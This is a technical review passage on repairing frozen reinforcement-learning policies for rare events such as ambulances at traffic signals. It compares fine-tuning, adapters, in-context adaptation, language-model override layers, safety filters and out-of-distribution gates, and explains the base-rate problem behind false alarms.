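$$D = \sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the original policy brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04, and changing them to 0.5 each gives 0.37. A penalty on divergence therefore discourages large changes much more than small ones.

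The success rate was 49.30% before fine-tuning. After two rounds, it was 46.73% without the penalty and 55.09% with it. The learning algorithm already limited the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a large change, so the penalty measures the total distance from the original policy.

The penalty also makes mistakes hard to correct if the original policy is almost certain to choose the wrong action during the rare event. In a simulator, engineers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to ordinary steps, since the software controls when events occur.

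### Adapters on a frozen policy

Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small added component, an *adapter*. The common method of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two smaller tables of numbers to a layer's table of weights, W:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,000, the adapter contains 32,000 weights, about 3% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original policy exactly.

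While the adapter is active, however, the model can forget as much as it would with full fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues found that the same base model, trained on the same data, kept 64.6% of its recall with LoRA and 64.3% with full fine-tuning. LoRA also lowered the model's score on questions about traffic from 28.7 to 22.3, while full fine-tuning raised it to 35.4. The driving model that declined after five rounds used adapters too. Fine-tuning changed only about 2 million weights in that system, which was built on a language model with half a billion.

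Mao and colleagues got better results from several adapters, each suited to different driving conditions. A small network chooses and combines them, and a separate component adds learned cues to the model's input. This design kept 79.0% of the original recall and scored 41.0 on the traffic questions. But it has to identify the current driving conditions, a problem much like the one an override layer's gate has to solve.

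### Updating the weights during or after use

Adapters of this kind still need training examples of the event. Some recent robot systems learn from the event itself. They use *vision-language-action models*, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes SALT, a method that changes some of a robot policy's weights in the middle of a task. SALT relies on the policy planning further ahead than it acts, as many robot policies do. One policy in the tests planned 50 actions, carried out eight and then planned again, so the 42 leftover actions covered the same future moments as the start of the new plan.

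If fog or blur spoils the camera image between two plans, the actions remaining from the earlier plan are still based on a clear image.

1. It adjusts a small set of parameters, 2,560 in this policy, so that the policy's plan from the spoiled image moves closer to the leftover plan.
2. The adjusted policy makes a new plan, and the robot carries out the first part.
3. The rest of that plan becomes the target for the next adjustment.
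4. When the task ends, the original parameters return.

In simulated tasks with a disruption that began partway through, the success rate rose from 43.9% to 53.2% for this policy and from 58.7% to 66.0% for another. On undisturbed tasks, success rates stayed within one percentage point of their original values. The method needs no reward and no examples of the disruption.

SALT needs a clear view at the start. When the images were bad from the beginning, success only rose from 32.5% to 32.9%. SALT also does no more than help a policy keep to a plan it has already made. That may get a robot through a patch of fog, but it wouldn't help a signal policy respond to an ambulance. A controller that chooses one phase at a time also has no leftover plan to learn from.

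The update is also slow, with a planning step taking 559 milliseconds with an update and 135 without. Lee and colleagues therefore use a gate that starts the updates when the camera image changes abruptly. With the first policy, the gate also triggered in 26.5% of undisturbed tasks, but these false alarms mainly waste computing time. Even with updates at every step, the success rate in undisturbed tasks was 69.5%, compared with 71.5% for the frozen policy.

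Another approach is to update the policy after the robot has made a set of attempts. *Juno* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 attempts by a robot arm in each of two new conditions. It used all the attempts to train a component that predicts the results of actions, since even a failed attempt shows what happens after a wrong action. It trained the policy only on the successful attempts because the failed ones don't show the right action.

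The number of successes in 20 trials rose from 8 to 13 with noise added to the camera images, and from 11 to 14 under changing light. With so few trials, either improvement could be due to chance. The method requires a policy that already succeeds sometimes, and either a setting where failures do little harm or perhaps a safety filter that stays on during the attempts.

### Learning without changing the weights

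A policy can also adapt without changing its weights if its inputs include a record of earlier attempts. This is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a component with a memory to an existing robot policy. At each step, the component receives the current image and instruction, the previous actions, the reward that followed them and a marker showing whether an attempt has just ended.

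To teach the component to use this record, Shi and colleagues first trained a robot policy in their simulated experiments by reinforcement learning on varied versions of six tasks. They saved the policy's attempts in order as it improved, then trained the component to reproduce each action given everything that had come before. To do this well, the component has to learn how behaviour changes in response to success and failure. It can then apply the same pattern to its own attempts when in use.

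The table gives success rates on these six tasks and on six new ones. The comparison method, reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, does change the weights.

| Tasks | Original policy | Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning | VLRLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six training tasks | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Six new tasks | 53.3% | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| All 12 | 50.9% | 60.0% | 63.4% |

VLRLA gained 17.6 percentage points on the training tasks, 7.3 on the new ones and 12.4 overall. It outperformed fine-tuning on the training tasks and roughly matched it on the new ones. But the new tasks were fairly similar to the old ones, so the result is weaker evidence about events unlike anything in training. For example, one new task involved placing an object to the right of another after training on placing it to the left.

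The need for repeated attempts is a bigger problem for rare events, because a policy gets only one attempt at handling an ambulance at a junction. On a real robot that placed fruit in a bowl or on a plate, VLRLA succeeded in 42% of first attempts, slightly below the original policy's 47%. Its success rate reached 62% by the fourth attempt.

Saving the record could help with this. In simulation, Shi and colleagues loaded the history from one run at the start of another run of the same task. The initial success rate rose from about 55% to 70% on one task and from about 65% to 85% on another. A city might use the record of one road closure to prepare for the next, much as Virtual Traffic Police reuses past incident reports.

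### What each option needs

| Option | Needed beforehand | Needed during the event |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with oversampling | A simulator of the event, a suitable reward and, for the weights, the event's true frequency | Inputs that show the event or its effects |
| Fine-tuning, with or without an adapter | Examples of the event, and ordinary data or a penalty to limit forgetting | The same inputs and, with several adapters, a way to choose between them |
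| Updating weights mid-task (SALT) | A policy that plans several actions ahead, and undisturbed runs for setting the gate | A clear view just before the disruption, and time for the updates |
| Updating after a set of attempts (Juno) | A policy that can sometimes succeed under the new conditions | Dozens of attempts, including failures, and a check on which ones succeeded |
| Adapting from memory (VLRLA) | Records of behaviour improving on related tasks | A reward signal and several attempts |

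An ambulance is gone within seconds, so only an override layer or a redesigned reward is realistic for it, and both require someone to have thought of ambulances in advance. Roadworks may last for weeks, so a controller could learn from the first day and do better for the rest of the closure, provided the city can accept that day's delays.

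## How the three approaches compare on the same task

Most results so far come from separate studies that used different roads, traffic and robots, so ranking the three approaches by their published numbers would be misleading. A fair test of an override layer would run three controllers under identical conditions: the frozen policy alone, the same policy with the layer, and a policy built for the rare event through a new reward or further training.

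Few studies come close to comparing all three approaches on the same task. In the closest traffic comparison, an unchanged policy with a language model layered on top roughly matched a policy trained for ambulances. In a drone experiment, an unchanged policy with a safety filter did worse than two policies whose training took the safety limits into account.

### A language-model reviewer against an ambulance reward

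The traffic comparison dates from 2024, when Pang and colleagues tested ILLM-TSC against EMVLight, whose reward gives ambulances priority. ILLM-TSC is an early reasoning layer, and the same group has since followed it with ReasonLight. It works in four steps:

1. Every five seconds, the trained policy proposes a phase from its traffic readings.
2. The software describes the junction in words, including how full the lanes are, how many cars are waiting, which movements have an emergency vehicle and which phase the policy proposed.
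3. GPT-4 judges whether the proposal is reasonable, explains its view and gives the number of the phase it recommends.
4. The software extracts that number. If it can't, it asks again, and after three unreadable answers the policy's proposal stands.

The last step protects against garbled output but not against a bad choice of phase.

Pang and colleagues tested the controllers at one simulated crossroads, first with clear communication and then with a degraded radio link that lost 20% of the readings and added noise to the rest. The table gives average waits in seconds. ADLight and SARL-TSC are trained controllers that give emergency vehicles no priority.

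| Controller | Ordinary vehicles, clear | Emergency vehicles, clear | Ordinary vehicles, degraded | Emergency vehicles, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADLight | 18.6 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| SARL-TSC | 14.3 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| EMVLight | 17.4 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| ILLM-TSC | 16.4 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.5 |

With clear communication, emergency vehicles waited 1.5 seconds longer under ILLM-TSC than under EMVLight, and ordinary vehicles waited 1 second less. On the degraded link, ILLM-TSC had shorter waits than EMVLight, by 3.5 seconds for emergency vehicles and 4.1 seconds for ordinary vehicles.

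Some of the percentages that Pang and colleagues quote don't match these figures. They state that emergency vehicles waited 13.0% longer under ILLM-TSC than under EMVLight, but an increase from 10.0 to 11.5 seconds is 15%. The 1.5-second gap is 13.0% of ILLM-TSC's 11.5 seconds.

They also state that EMVLight raised the average wait for all vehicles by 19.4% in normal conditions, which they blame on the difficulty of balancing ambulances against other traffic in its reward. The increase was only about 6%, from 16.4 to 17.4 seconds. The 19.4% matches the degraded link, where the 4.1-second gap is 19.4% of EMVLight's 21.1 seconds. The case against putting ambulances in the reward is therefore much weaker than they suggest, at least when the readings are good. The 35% improvement they report for emergency vehicles on the degraded link is also wrong and should be about 27%.

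Even the corrected gaps may be due to chance. The results include no measure of spread, and the test probably contained very few emergency vehicles. Ten of the eleven average waits published for emergency vehicles are whole or half seconds, compared with one of the eleven for ordinary vehicles. Averages over two vehicles would produce that pattern if the simulator counts waiting in whole seconds. ILLM-TSC's emergency vehicles also waited 2 seconds less on the degraded link than on the clear one. Worse readings are very unlikely to have shortened their waits, so this difference is probably chance, and it is larger than the 1.5-second gap between the two systems.

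A single crossroads doesn't suit EMVLight either, because there is no route to choose and no next junction to prepare for the emergency vehicle. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) presents EMVLight as a system for whole networks.

The GPT-4 layer in ILLM-TSC was also built to handle ambulances, through its instructions rather than through training. The software flagged the movement with the emergency vehicle for GPT-4, and the degraded link corrupted five traffic readings but not this information. The prompt also included the rule that emergency vehicles have priority. When the researchers removed the group of hints containing that rule, GPT-4 still identified the emergency vehicle but tended to favour the movement with the most traffic.

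Like the VLMLight tests, the experiment doesn't include a simple pre-emption rule. It also doesn't test ILLM-TSC's own policy without the language model, so we can't tell how much the language model's review added. Robotics research has a similar gap. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) lists five studies of learned recovery from failure, and only two keep the original policy frozen in use. None of the five compares the learned recovery with a simple scripted one that takes over and hands back control under the same conditions.

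The 2026 ReasonLight experiments include the frozen policy alone but no controller built for emergencies. When Pang and colleagues added the override layer, emergency waits fell to 2.53 seconds in Massy and fell similarly in Hong Kong, but ordinary waits rose by 20% in Massy and 11% in Hong Kong.

The paper describes ambulances and blocked roads as unseen events because the policy never trained on them and nobody wrote a special prompt for either. But the general guidelines in the prompt include serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked movements. Without both these guidelines and the instructions to reason step by step, emergency vehicles in Hong Kong waited 11.33 seconds, not much less than under the policy alone.

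### A drone with a filter, a penalty or both

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, made a cleaner comparison with their predictive safety filter. In simulation, a small drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. At each of 250 steps, it earned

$$r = e^{-2d^2},$$

where *d* is its distance in metres from where it should be. Perfect flight would score 250. A constant error of 33 centimetres would score about 200, and one of 28 centimetres about 214.

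The drone also had to stay within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. The researchers trained several policies, of which three matter most here:

- The unchanged policy learned only to follow the path. Adding the filter afterwards makes it an ordinary override-layer design.
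- The penalty policy lost 0.1 points in training for every step outside the limits, which is a reward redesign.
- The filter-trained policy practised with the filter correcting its actions. It also lost points for large corrections, and it started every attempt from a state that the filter could keep safe.

The researchers trained each policy five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The ± figures show the spread across these runs. The last column shows how abruptly the control commands changed under the filter, so lower values mean smoother control.

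| Policy | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 ± 17.0 |
| Penalty | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 ± 2.9 |
| Filter-trained | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |

The return measures only how well the drone follows the path, so breaking a limit does not lower it. A safe drone therefore can't be expected to reach the unchanged policy's 222.1. All the policies broke limits without the filter, and none did with it.

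Under the filter, the unchanged policy scored 10.1 points less than the penalty policy and 13.9 less than the filter-trained one. Its control was also by far the most abrupt, though this varied enormously between runs. Changing the reward recovered most of the lost return and gave the smoothest control of the three. The penalty policy still scored 3.8 points less than the filter-trained one, but that difference is small next to spreads of about 14, so the simulation gives little reason to prefer either on return alone.

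But the penalty policy depends on a well-chosen penalty. At 1 point per violation, its return under the filter fell to 199.1, slightly below the unchanged policy's, and training with larger penalties failed to converge. During training, the unchanged policy broke limits on 82.8% of steps, the penalty policy on 67.0%, and the filter-trained policy on 0.22%. Violations during training hardly matter in a simulator, but they could rule out the first two methods for training on a real machine.

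On a real drone, the unchanged policy was further behind. The researchers trained new policies in a more realistic simulator, then flew each one five times around a flatter figure of eight with the filter on. Out of a maximum return of 375, the unchanged policy scored 263.5 ± 7.7, a policy trained with a 1-point penalty scored 311.7 ± 4.4, and the filter-trained policy scored 316.1 ± 1.4. The two policies that had learned about the limits in some way were again close together, and their lead of about 50 points over the unchanged policy was far larger than the variation between flights. The abruptness scores were 237.3 for the unchanged policy, 143.8 for the penalty policy and 199.9 for the filter-trained policy, so the penalty policy was again the smoothest.

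The filter-trained policy's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the researchers removed the filter in simulation, because the policy had learned to fly a drone that the filter was correcting. Another version, trained with a penalty on corrections ten times as large, averaged 210.7 both with and without the filter, but the spread of its returns rose from 14 with the filter to 50 without it. An engineer who trains a policy this way has to treat the filter as a permanent part of the controller and consider what happens if it fails.

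The experiment supports training for known limits, but it didn't test unexpected events. The filter had every limit in advance, and the drone faced no new obstacle or rotor failure.

### Later comparisons of rewards and filters

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested the same components on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter used a control barrier function, and the safety reward penalised actions that the filter would have changed. The table gives success rates over more than 1,000 random layouts.

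| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Ordinary reward, filter on | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward, filter on | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The most important combination here, in the top row, was not tested, so the results don't show how well a filter works on an unchanged policy. A suitable reward raised success from 51.4% to 91.9% without any override. A policy trained with the filter and still using it did better than one with the reward alone.

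The policy trained with the filter but without the safety reward came to depend on the filter, as in the drone experiment. Training with both largely solved this problem, but without the filter, the resulting policy was only 0.8 percentage points ahead of the one trained with the safety reward alone. The advantage was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement. The policy trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the safety reward alone.

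How much a policy depends on its filter also varies with the learning method. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), three simulated agents had to avoid each other and four obstacles. After training on filtered experience, the policy from one standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes when the filter was removed, and the policy from another collided in 8.0%. Adding a training term that copied a filtered reference controller eliminated collisions in this setting. With 16 agents, a number not used in training, the policies collided in 2% to 13% of episodes.

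A penalty in the reward does not always make a policy as safe as a filter, or shield, does. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded learners with unshielded ones that received a strong penalty for violations, repeating each run 100 times. The unshielded learners were generally less safe, especially in a crossroads task. In the same study, the first update to the shield, after 1,000 episodes, reduced the learner's reward. The reward then recovered because the policy could adapt to the new shield, which a frozen policy could not have done.

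*Learning When to Act* (2026) supports the same conclusion for controllers that decide how long to wait between commands. With a run-time override and a reward for stability, a controller balancing a pole on a cart could leave 0.308 seconds between commands. Without the override, the interval fell to 0.167 seconds and the cart's position varied more. But the version without the override also lacked the penalty for triggering it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the override's effect.

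#### Why training with the filter can reach the best safe return

Oh and colleagues proved that, in principle, a filter need not reduce performance at all. Let φ(π) be policy π with its actions passed through a perfect filter, and let J be the expected return. Starting from a state where safety is possible,

$$\max_{\pi} J\big(\phi(\pi)\big) = \max_{\pi\,\text{safe}} J(\pi).$$

A perfect filter doesn't change safe actions, so it doesn't change the best safe policy, and the left side is at least as large as the right. Every filtered policy is also safe, so the left side can't be larger.

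The result applies to the best policy for the filtered system, which training with the filter aims to find. For a frozen policy π₀, the return J(φ(π₀)) can be anywhere below that maximum. If π₀ learned to drive down a street that has since closed, the filter will stop it at the barrier, but a policy trained with the filter could learn the detour.

Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a point without hitting anything. They trained each method five times. One method used a filter during training that simulated whether the car could still stop safely after each action. Training with this filter caused no violations, and the final return matched or exceeded the returns from unfiltered training and from a standard constrained method. They did not test adding the filter to a frozen policy.

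*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Its filter is a trained network, so it needs no model of the robot but offers no formal guarantee. In simulation, the robot walked while keeping clear of a person. It stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter.

The researchers also compared FAITH with policies whose objectives included safety, through penalties, automatically adjusted weights or alternating updates, on two simpler tasks. From starting points where safety was possible, FAITH earned the highest return of any method that never broke a limit. FAITH trains its task policy with the filter in place, so this result supports separating safety from the reward, but not leaving the policy unchanged.

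### What each repair costs in ordinary performance

The case for freezing the policy is stronger when training was expensive and the policy already works well. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to turn and move objects without dropping them, then added a learned filter that adjusts the frozen policy's actions. They tested the hand on the same 1,200 goals with and without the filter. They used four objects, including a wineglass and a knife, and tracked them with motion capture.

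The filter cut drops from 16 to 4, but the hand missed 44 more goals, and the share it reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. This trade-off may be worthwhile for fragile objects but not for ones that a fall wouldn't damage, and an operator can adjust it by changing a single number. When the hand relied on its own camera instead, the filter cut drops from 88 to 46, and the hand reached 62 fewer goals.

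The reward already included a penalty for drops, so the obvious alternative was to increase it. Chuang and colleagues rejected this because training a new policy takes 28 to 30 hours for most objects, while training the filter takes about 4. They also argue that it would be hard to design a reward that balances avoiding drops against reaching goals. These are good practical reasons, but their tests of design choices don't include a larger penalty, so they can't show which method controls the hand better.

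Other filters did worse on the same policy. In simulation with the rubber duck, the chosen filter reduced drops from 9.1% of goals to 4.5% and lowered success by less than one percentage point. Another learned filter had a similar drop rate but lowered success by about ten points. A poor result with one override layer may therefore be weak evidence of how well another could work.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how retraining affected both event performance and ordinary performance. They collected failures, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, from one simulated robot-arm policy. A person took control near the start of each training failure and completed the task. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,320 of these recoveries and tested it on separate failures, restarting every version of the policy from the same states.

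On the 240 failures in the main test, fine-tuning on recoveries raised the recovery rate by 29.4 percentage points compared with the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. Adding the failed attempts as negative examples did not clearly raise the rate further. But when the robot started the tasks normally, the fine-tuned policy's success rate was 30.0 points lower than the unchanged policy's.

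Mixing the original demonstrations into the training data reduced the loss to 16.5 points, though recovery also became less frequent. This experiment tested mixed data directly, which the driving studies did not. But much of the benefit depended on a generous time limit. Under a stricter one, the loss was 33.2 points without the demonstrations and 30.9 with them. Li and colleagues treat the results from normal starts as exploratory, but a loss of this size would outweigh the gain for a robot that seldom fails.

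A separate recovery layer would avoid that loss as long as it stayed inactive during normal operation. The person who took control in the training failures completed the task in 88.8% of attempts, so most of these failures were recoverable. The main comparison doesn't include an automatic layer, which would need to recognise each failure as well as recover from it. The person taking over didn't have to recognise failures, because an annotator had already marked where each one began.

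## Whether the system can recognise a rare event in time

In FailPoint-X a person rescued the robot arm, but an override layer in service depends entirely on its gate to trigger it. If the gate detects 60% of ambulances and the layer handles 95% of those well, the system handles 57% of ambulances well, and a better layer could raise that to 60% at most. A gate that triggers too often also does harm, because the layer then replaces a tested policy on ordinary days.

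Some gates use a simple check, as when Auto GCAS compares a predicted path with the ground or a pre-emption receiver detects a coded signal from an ambulance. For events that engineers can't detect by measuring a distance or receiving a code, researchers have tried three other tests: how uncertain the policy is about its action, how much the inputs differ from past inputs, and how a language model assesses the scene.

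### The policy's own uncertainty

*Monte Carlo dropout* estimates a network's uncertainty by running the same observation through it many times, with a new random set of its units switched off each time. If the action probabilities vary a lot between passes, the network probably had little training on similar observations.

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, calculate two quantities from *N* passes. Both use *entropy*, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely:

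$$H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a).$$

If pᵢ is the set of action probabilities from pass *i*, and p̄ is the average over all passes, then

$$U_e=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i), \qquad U_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i).$$

The first, *epistemic* uncertainty, measures disagreement between passes and should fall with more training. The second, *aleatoric* uncertainty, measures uncertainty within each pass, and more data may not reduce it. The gate triggers when their sum, H(p̄), reaches a threshold, τ, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a signal has two phases. If half the passes give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9, the total is 0.69, and more than half of it comes from disagreement. If every pass gives 0.5 and 0.5, the total is also 0.69, but there is no disagreement. The second case may mean only that both roads are equally busy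 and either phase would do.

The gate can also make the opposite error and fail to trigger, as with the ambulance on the side road. If nothing in the observation identifies the ambulance, the passes give the same range of results as for a van. A policy that gives the main road an average probability of 0.97 has a total uncertainty of 0.13, with or without the ambulance, which is below a gate threshold of 0.5. An ambulance flag would hardly change the policy's probabilities if the policy had learned to ignore it.

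The same thing can happen when the event is clearly visible. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When it could be anywhere during testing, the policy tended to ignore it and keep running right. The researchers added a gate that switched control to an expert policy when the original policy was uncertain, and tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels.

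All five did better than no help. But the gate mostly triggered at the right-hand wall, after the character had already passed the coin. Handing over control just as often but at random moments worked significantly better.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more gates directly on the test levels. One received the screen image and called the expert at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the policy's internal representation and called the expert at 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. The policy's network had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough to earn the reward.

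Those two gates needed examples of the event, which engineers often won't have. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark for a more realistic problem, in which the system must learn when to hand over to an expert without having encountered that expert or the new conditions in training.

Dropout may also be a poor way to measure uncertainty. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues found in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that training several estimators on different samples of the data tended to be more reliable. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise reports success with ensembles of networks and failure with a form of dropout. Even with a better estimate, the system couldn't detect an ambulance that is missing from its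 inputs.

### ASK: consulting a language model when the policy is uncertain

Monteiro and colleagues used the dropout gate in a system called ASK (Adaptive Safety through Knowledge). They tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which a character must cross a grid from start to goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is the share of games won. ASK chooses each move as follows.

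1. The trained policy proposes a move: up, down, left or right.
2. The software makes 100 passes with 20% of the units switched off and calculates the total uncertainty.
3. If the total is below τ, the policy's move goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, a language model receives a prompt that gives the positions of the character and the goal, and the contents of the squares one and two steps away in each direction. The prompt also includes the policy's move, presented as an autopilot's suggestion.
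5. The model's answer replaces the policy's move. If the answer isn't a valid move, the policy's move stands.

The researchers prompted the model to replace an unsafe suggestion and, if several moves were safe, to choose one that led closer to the goal. They used seven Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights), and did not train them on the game. They set τ separately for each model and grid size, using layouts kept out of the final test.

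ASK did not meaningfully improve the win rate on new layouts of the same size as those in training. The policy alone won 93% of games on 6×6 grids, 86% on 7×7 and 79% on 8×8. No language model raised any of these figures by more than one percentage point, and the 3-billion-parameter model lowered the 8×8 figure to 71%.

The researchers then took the policy trained on 8×8 grids and tested it on smaller ones, where it almost always failed. The table gives the average reward.

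| Grid | Policy alone | With 1.5 billion parameters | With 3 to 14 billion | With 32 billion | With 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

With the two largest models, ASK often succeeded where failure had been nearly certain, without any retraining. But in these tests it consulted the language model at every step, as a system with no gate would, so the results can't show whether the gate picks the right moments.

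It is also unclear what the policy contributed, since the language model decided every move. Monteiro and colleagues report that language models alone scored near zero on test layouts, but those layouts were the larger, same-size grids. Their comparison also does not include a short program that avoids holes and moves towards the goal, as the prompt instructs.

The same-size tests are more informative about the gate, because it did not trigger at every step. With the 32-billion-parameter model, ASK's gate triggered requests for advice at 32% to 57% of steps. The advice never changed the policy's move, so the requests took time without any benefit.

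### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A gate can instead examine the inputs and ignore the policy's probabilities. One common design learns from normal operation to predict the next state, s_{t+1}, from the current state and action. Several networks each produce several predictions, ŝ, and the score is the smallest error among them:

$$z_t=\min_{\hat s}\,\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s\rVert^2.$$

If a green light that normally releases two cars in five seconds releases none, even the best prediction is wrong and the score rises, so this gate could detect a blocked road. But an ambulance that moves through the queue like a van fits the predictions, so the score stays low.

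*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, introducing one of nine faults a third of the way through each flight. The prediction-error detector did best overall. On average, it scored a faulty moment higher than a normal one 87.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No detector was best for every fault. For a fault that changed the effect of the main engine, even the best detector scored the faulty moment higher only 63.6% of the time.

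These detectors would be less useful as alarms than their rankings suggest. With its threshold set to catch 95% of faulty steps, the prediction-error detector also triggered on 37.8% of normal ones. With the much stricter threshold used for alarms, it took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to trigger. A detector based on recent averages and trends took 49 steps. Small changes were harder to detect than large ones, so a gate may miss a road that is only slightly icy.

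Later in the year, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors in six environments. When set to catch 95% of abnormal steps, the paper's new detector had the lowest false alarm rate of the 15, at 12.8% of normal steps. It scores a step in 1.7 microseconds but averages its scores over the last 20 steps. For a traffic signal that makes a decision every five seconds, 20 steps take 100 seconds, and an ambulance could be gone before the average rises enough to trigger the detector.

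### Judging what the scene means

A dangerous scene can consist entirely of familiar objects. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. A driving system detected them as a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. They were real traffic lights, but the system mistakenly treated them as signals for the road.

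A *semantic gate* uses a language model to judge a description of the scene, as VLMLight does when it selects a branch. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), several language models label driving scenes as normal or anomalous and give a confidence score. An engineer could use this score to set a threshold.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divide the judgement into a fast stage and a slow one. The fast stage converts the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings of past normal scenes. In the simplest version, the score for the current embedding, e_t, is

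$$s(e_t)=-\max_{e_i\in D}\frac{e_i^{\top}e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert},$$

where *D* is the set of past embeddings. A scene identical to a past one scores −1, and less similar scenes score higher. The threshold is the score that 95% of normal scenes stay below. When a scene exceeds it, a larger language model decides whether the anomaly matters.

In simulated driving, the best text-based version of the fast stage caught 95% of anomalies with false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. This version received a correct list of the objects present, which a real camera system can't guarantee. A version that used image embeddings directly caught 86%, also with 5% false alarms. But its false alarms rose to 57% when its past scenes included only routes without anomalies, because unfamiliar streets looked anomalous too.

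The researchers tested the slow stage on written scenes from an imaginary air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did little better than guessing. Today's models would probably do better than either.

The table compares the three gates on the two traffic events.

| Gate | Ambulance that the policy's inputs don't identify | Blocked road | Typical false alarm |
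|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's uncertainty | Missed | Noticed only if the readings make the policy less certain | Two phases that are about equally good |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Missed if the detector has the same inputs | Noticed when cars fail to move on green | Harmless novelty, such as traffic from a festival |
| Meaning of the scene | Noticed if a camera shows it and the model recognises it | Noticed if a camera shows the obstruction | A van mistaken for an ambulance |

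### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate gate produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare enough. Suppose an ambulance is waiting at 1 in 10,000 decisions, and the gate detects 99% of ambulances but also triggers at 1% of ordinary decisions. In a million decisions, 100 involve an ambulance, and the gate catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 decisions, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or 1 in 102, are real.

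In general, if *p* is the frequency of the event, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

At one decision every five seconds, the junction would have about 173 false alarms a day. If the layer switches the light at every alarm, and each switch holds 12 cars for 10 seconds, it makes 102 switches for each ambulance that it saves 20 seconds. To justify this, a second of delay to an ambulance would have to count more than 612 times as much as a second of delay to a car, compared with six times if every alarm were real.

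Catching every ambulance would barely help, because only 1 alarm in 101 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. At the 95% detection rate and 12.8% false-alarm rate of the best detector in the 2026 comparison, only about 1 alarm in 1,350 would be real. A pre-emption receiver largely avoids false alarms, because ordinary cars don't transmit the code.

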